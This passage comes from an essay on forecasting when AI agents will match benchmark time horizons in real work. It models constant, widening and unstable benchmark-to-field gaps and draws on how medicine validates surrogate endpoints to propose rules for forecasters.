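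Lifland revised the model in May 2025, and its median moved from 2028 to 2030. The authors later accepted that their date for saturating RE-Bench fit poorly with the time-horizon trend, and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the method. The best RE-Bench score by the end of 2025 was 1.13. By mid-2026 their successor model combined three ways of predicting an "automated coder", with weights that each author chose. They had also added a simpler model based on uplift (how much AI speeds up the people who use it). They judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

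### A constant gap

The simplest assumption is that the field horizon is always the benchmark horizon divided by some number k. Both then double every d months, and the field reaches any threshold later than the benchmark by

delay = d × log₂(k)

If k is 4 and d is 4 months, the field horizon reaches the threshold two doublings, or 8 months, after the benchmark does. Doubling k to 8 adds only 4 months. Under this assumption, a forecaster can be quite wrong about the size of the gap without being very wrong about the date.

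Lifland's other method, which extends the time-horizon trend directly, contains a ratio of this kind. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work but ten years on an extended version of METR's tasks, so k is 20. With his doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay is about 19 months.

Companies have since published data on agents in their own research, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such data with benchmark horizons and estimated that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. If horizons double every four months and these ratios stay constant, the horizons inside the companies trail the benchmark by 20 or 21 months.

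Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' results on other tests, so they are not METR measurements. His ratios of 33 and 41 match each company's model with its own estimated horizon. This is a fairer comparison than his much larger ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company as of 1 September.

The ratio of benchmark to field horizons also depends on the success rate. Naam's figures imply that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents there finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon is therefore probably a little under three hours, or about 15 times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks it seems to be only four or five times as long. At 50% success, the ratio would therefore be closer to 10 than to 33, and the delay about 13 months.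 These figures may not all describe the same month or model, so the 10 is very rough.

In the company's own work, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and agents fail many short tasks. Some of those short tasks may be impossible for anyone with the agent's information, an objection Naam discusses. Results also depend on which tasks are chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier, describes a system that can do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, provided the tasks are well defined and a person directs the work.

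### A widening gap

If field performance grows more slowly than the benchmark, the delay keeps getting longer. Suppose the threshold is five doublings away, about the distance from a five-hour horizon to a working month, and the benchmark horizon doubles every four months while the field horizon doubles every eight.

| Illustration | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Months to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
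| Benchmark | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Field, four times lower, same growth | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Field, same starting level, half the growth rate | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Field, four times lower, half the growth rate | 7 | 8 | 56 |

The gap's growth rate throws the forecast off more than its starting size does, and it is harder to measure. With these numbers, the ratio between benchmark and field grows only 1.7-fold in six months. Noise could easily hide a change of that size, since the upper limit on METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. After 18 months the ratio would have grown 4.8-fold, which should be visible.

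The evidence so far doesn't settle which case applies. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, which favours a constant gap. When maintainers reviewed AI-written code for METR, the share they accepted rose each year, but more slowly than the benchmark score, with a large margin of error. Merali found that a year of model progress cut the time workers needed for a task by only about 8%. Naam reports that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extended trend implied, but that covers four months at one company.

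### No stable gap

A score may also measure something that has little to do with the job. For example, five successive models might have benchmark horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and field horizons of 30, 50, 20, 60 and 35 minutes. Dividing each benchmark horizon by the matching field horizon gives k values of 2, 2.4, 12, 8 and 27, but k for the next model could be almost anything. Extending the benchmark trend, however smooth, therefore doesn't predict when models will reach a given horizon in the field.

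Seven language models' scores on MedQA had almost no correlation with their accuracy on matching hospital records. For models that predict the response to treatment for oesophageal cancer, internal scores rose over the years while scores on outside data fell. When test scores don't track performance in the field, a forecaster has to start from field measurements, even if there are only a few, or admit that the scores can't support a date.

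### How medicine validates a surrogate endpoint

Medical researchers face the same choice when they decide whether a quick measurement can stand in for a slow one. Even if patients with better readings live longer, a treatment that improves the reading may not help them. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose full results appeared in 1991, tested two drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

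Researchers therefore ask whether a treatment that improves the surrogate also improves the outcome, and by how much. They collect many randomised trials that measured both and plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. They then fit a line and check how well it predicts a trial they left out of the fit.

Suppose that across a dozen cancer trials, each 10% cut in relapses goes with a 6% cut in deaths. A new drug that cuts relapses by 30% should then cut deaths by about 18%. Relapse is a useful surrogate for deaths if past drugs with that effect on relapses cut deaths by 15% to 21%, but not if their effects ranged from a 10% rise in deaths to a 40% fall, even though the average is the same.

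Passing this check validates a surrogate only for treatments like those in the trials. A drug that works differently may change the surrogate without affecting the outcome. Software that draws boxes around polyps seems to have changed the adenoma detection rate in this way, although the rate had been a good sign when it was the work of careful doctors.

Benchmarks have a similar weakness. A company can raise a score by making its models better in general or by training them on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Epoch AI reports that some of the forecasters in the 2025 survey expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies optimise for it. The past relation between a score and real work might not hold if companies change how they train their models.

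### The paired data that exist

To validate a benchmark in the same way, researchers would need to follow one kind of work through several generations of models. For each new model they would record the gain on the benchmark and the gain in the field, measured against a comparison group that doesn't get the new model. They would have to repeat this at more than one workplace and decide how to measure the field result before seeing it.

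Few studies come close. Merali's experiments with 13 models are probably the nearest, but the workers only had a chatbot and did short tasks. METR's maintainers judged work from several generations of models, but the maintainers came from only three projects. Four models have both a GDPval rating and a Remote Labor Index result, which gives three steps from one model to the next. In one of those steps, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Three steps are too few to show whether the relation is good or bad, and the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are themselves a benchmark. Colonoscopy researchers, by comparison, had 21 randomised trials to pool.

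AI companies have much better data than outsiders. They know which of their models their staff used, for what, and how often the work was good enough to keep. METR examined such evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Hospitals had a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model until researchers at Michigan published their own test.

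### Rules for forecasters

**A test should give a model only the information available at the time.** Version 1 of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.87 on complete records and 0.47 when researchers counted only scores from before doctors began to act. A bug report copied after the repair can leak the answer in the same way if it includes comments that point to the faulty line. A fair test gives the model the report as it stood on the first day and uses problems people solved after the model's training data ended.

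Forecasting methods also need testing on data they weren't fitted to. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits its trend only to models released before coding agents took off, then compares the line with later models. This tests the trend in scores, but it can't show that the scores carried over into use.

**Use the unit that the user meets.** Version 2 of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts when researchers scored each hospital stay once, and 0.62 when they scored the hourly predictions. For someone who delegates work to an AI, the relevant unit is usually the time saved on a whole job, including the time spent checking it:

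time saved = p × t − c

Here p is the chance that the AI's work is usable, t is how long the person would take without AI, and c is the time the person spends writing instructions and checking the result. Suppose p is 0.46 and t is three hours. If instructions and checking take 40 minutes, the person saves about 43 minutes per job on average. If they take 90 minutes, the person loses about 7 minutes. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a worker will save or lose time. The developers in METR's first trial may have lost time this way without noticing.

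**Results are likely to vary between sites and tasks.** The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Inside OpenAI, agents handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Separate dates for monitoring experiments, writing difficult code and choosing research questions would be more useful and easier to check than a single date for "AI can do research", which hides this variation.

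The gap is a reason to widen a forecast's range in both directions, not only to move dates later. Most imaging algorithms lost accuracy on outside data, and one in four lost a lot, but 19% stayed level or improved. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI even though earlier tests had been discouraging. AI companies' revenue was nearly double the median forecast in the 2025 survey.

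For example, if a benchmark is four doublings short of a threshold, a trend of four months per doubling reaches it in 16 months.

| Case | k | Months per doubling | Doublings for the field | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Late | 32 | 8 | 9 | 72 |

A k of 0.5 means the model does better in the field than on the benchmark, which can happen when benchmark makers choose tasks that earlier models failed. The doubling time could also be shorter than three months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a four-month doubling time halved to two months, the middle case would take 12 months instead of 24. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so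 it is weaker evidence about k than about doubling time.

**A forecast should state the real-world result that would settle it.** Dutta and colleagues scored the same sepsis predictions against three definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94, so choosing the definition afterwards can change the result considerably. Hinton's latest claim about radiology has no date, so it can't be proven wrong. A forecast that can be proven wrong might read: "By the end of 2028, a randomised trial with at least 100 professional programmers, on tasks they listed before randomisation, will find that AI cuts completion time by half or more." This specifies the workers, the measure, the size of the effect and the deadline.

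The forecaster also has to say who will judge the result. Human evaluators are expensive, but once newer models arrived, the automated judge for the freelance projects accepted two to three times as many projects as the human evaluators did. A forecast about whether clients will accept the work should therefore be settled by people who inspect the files.
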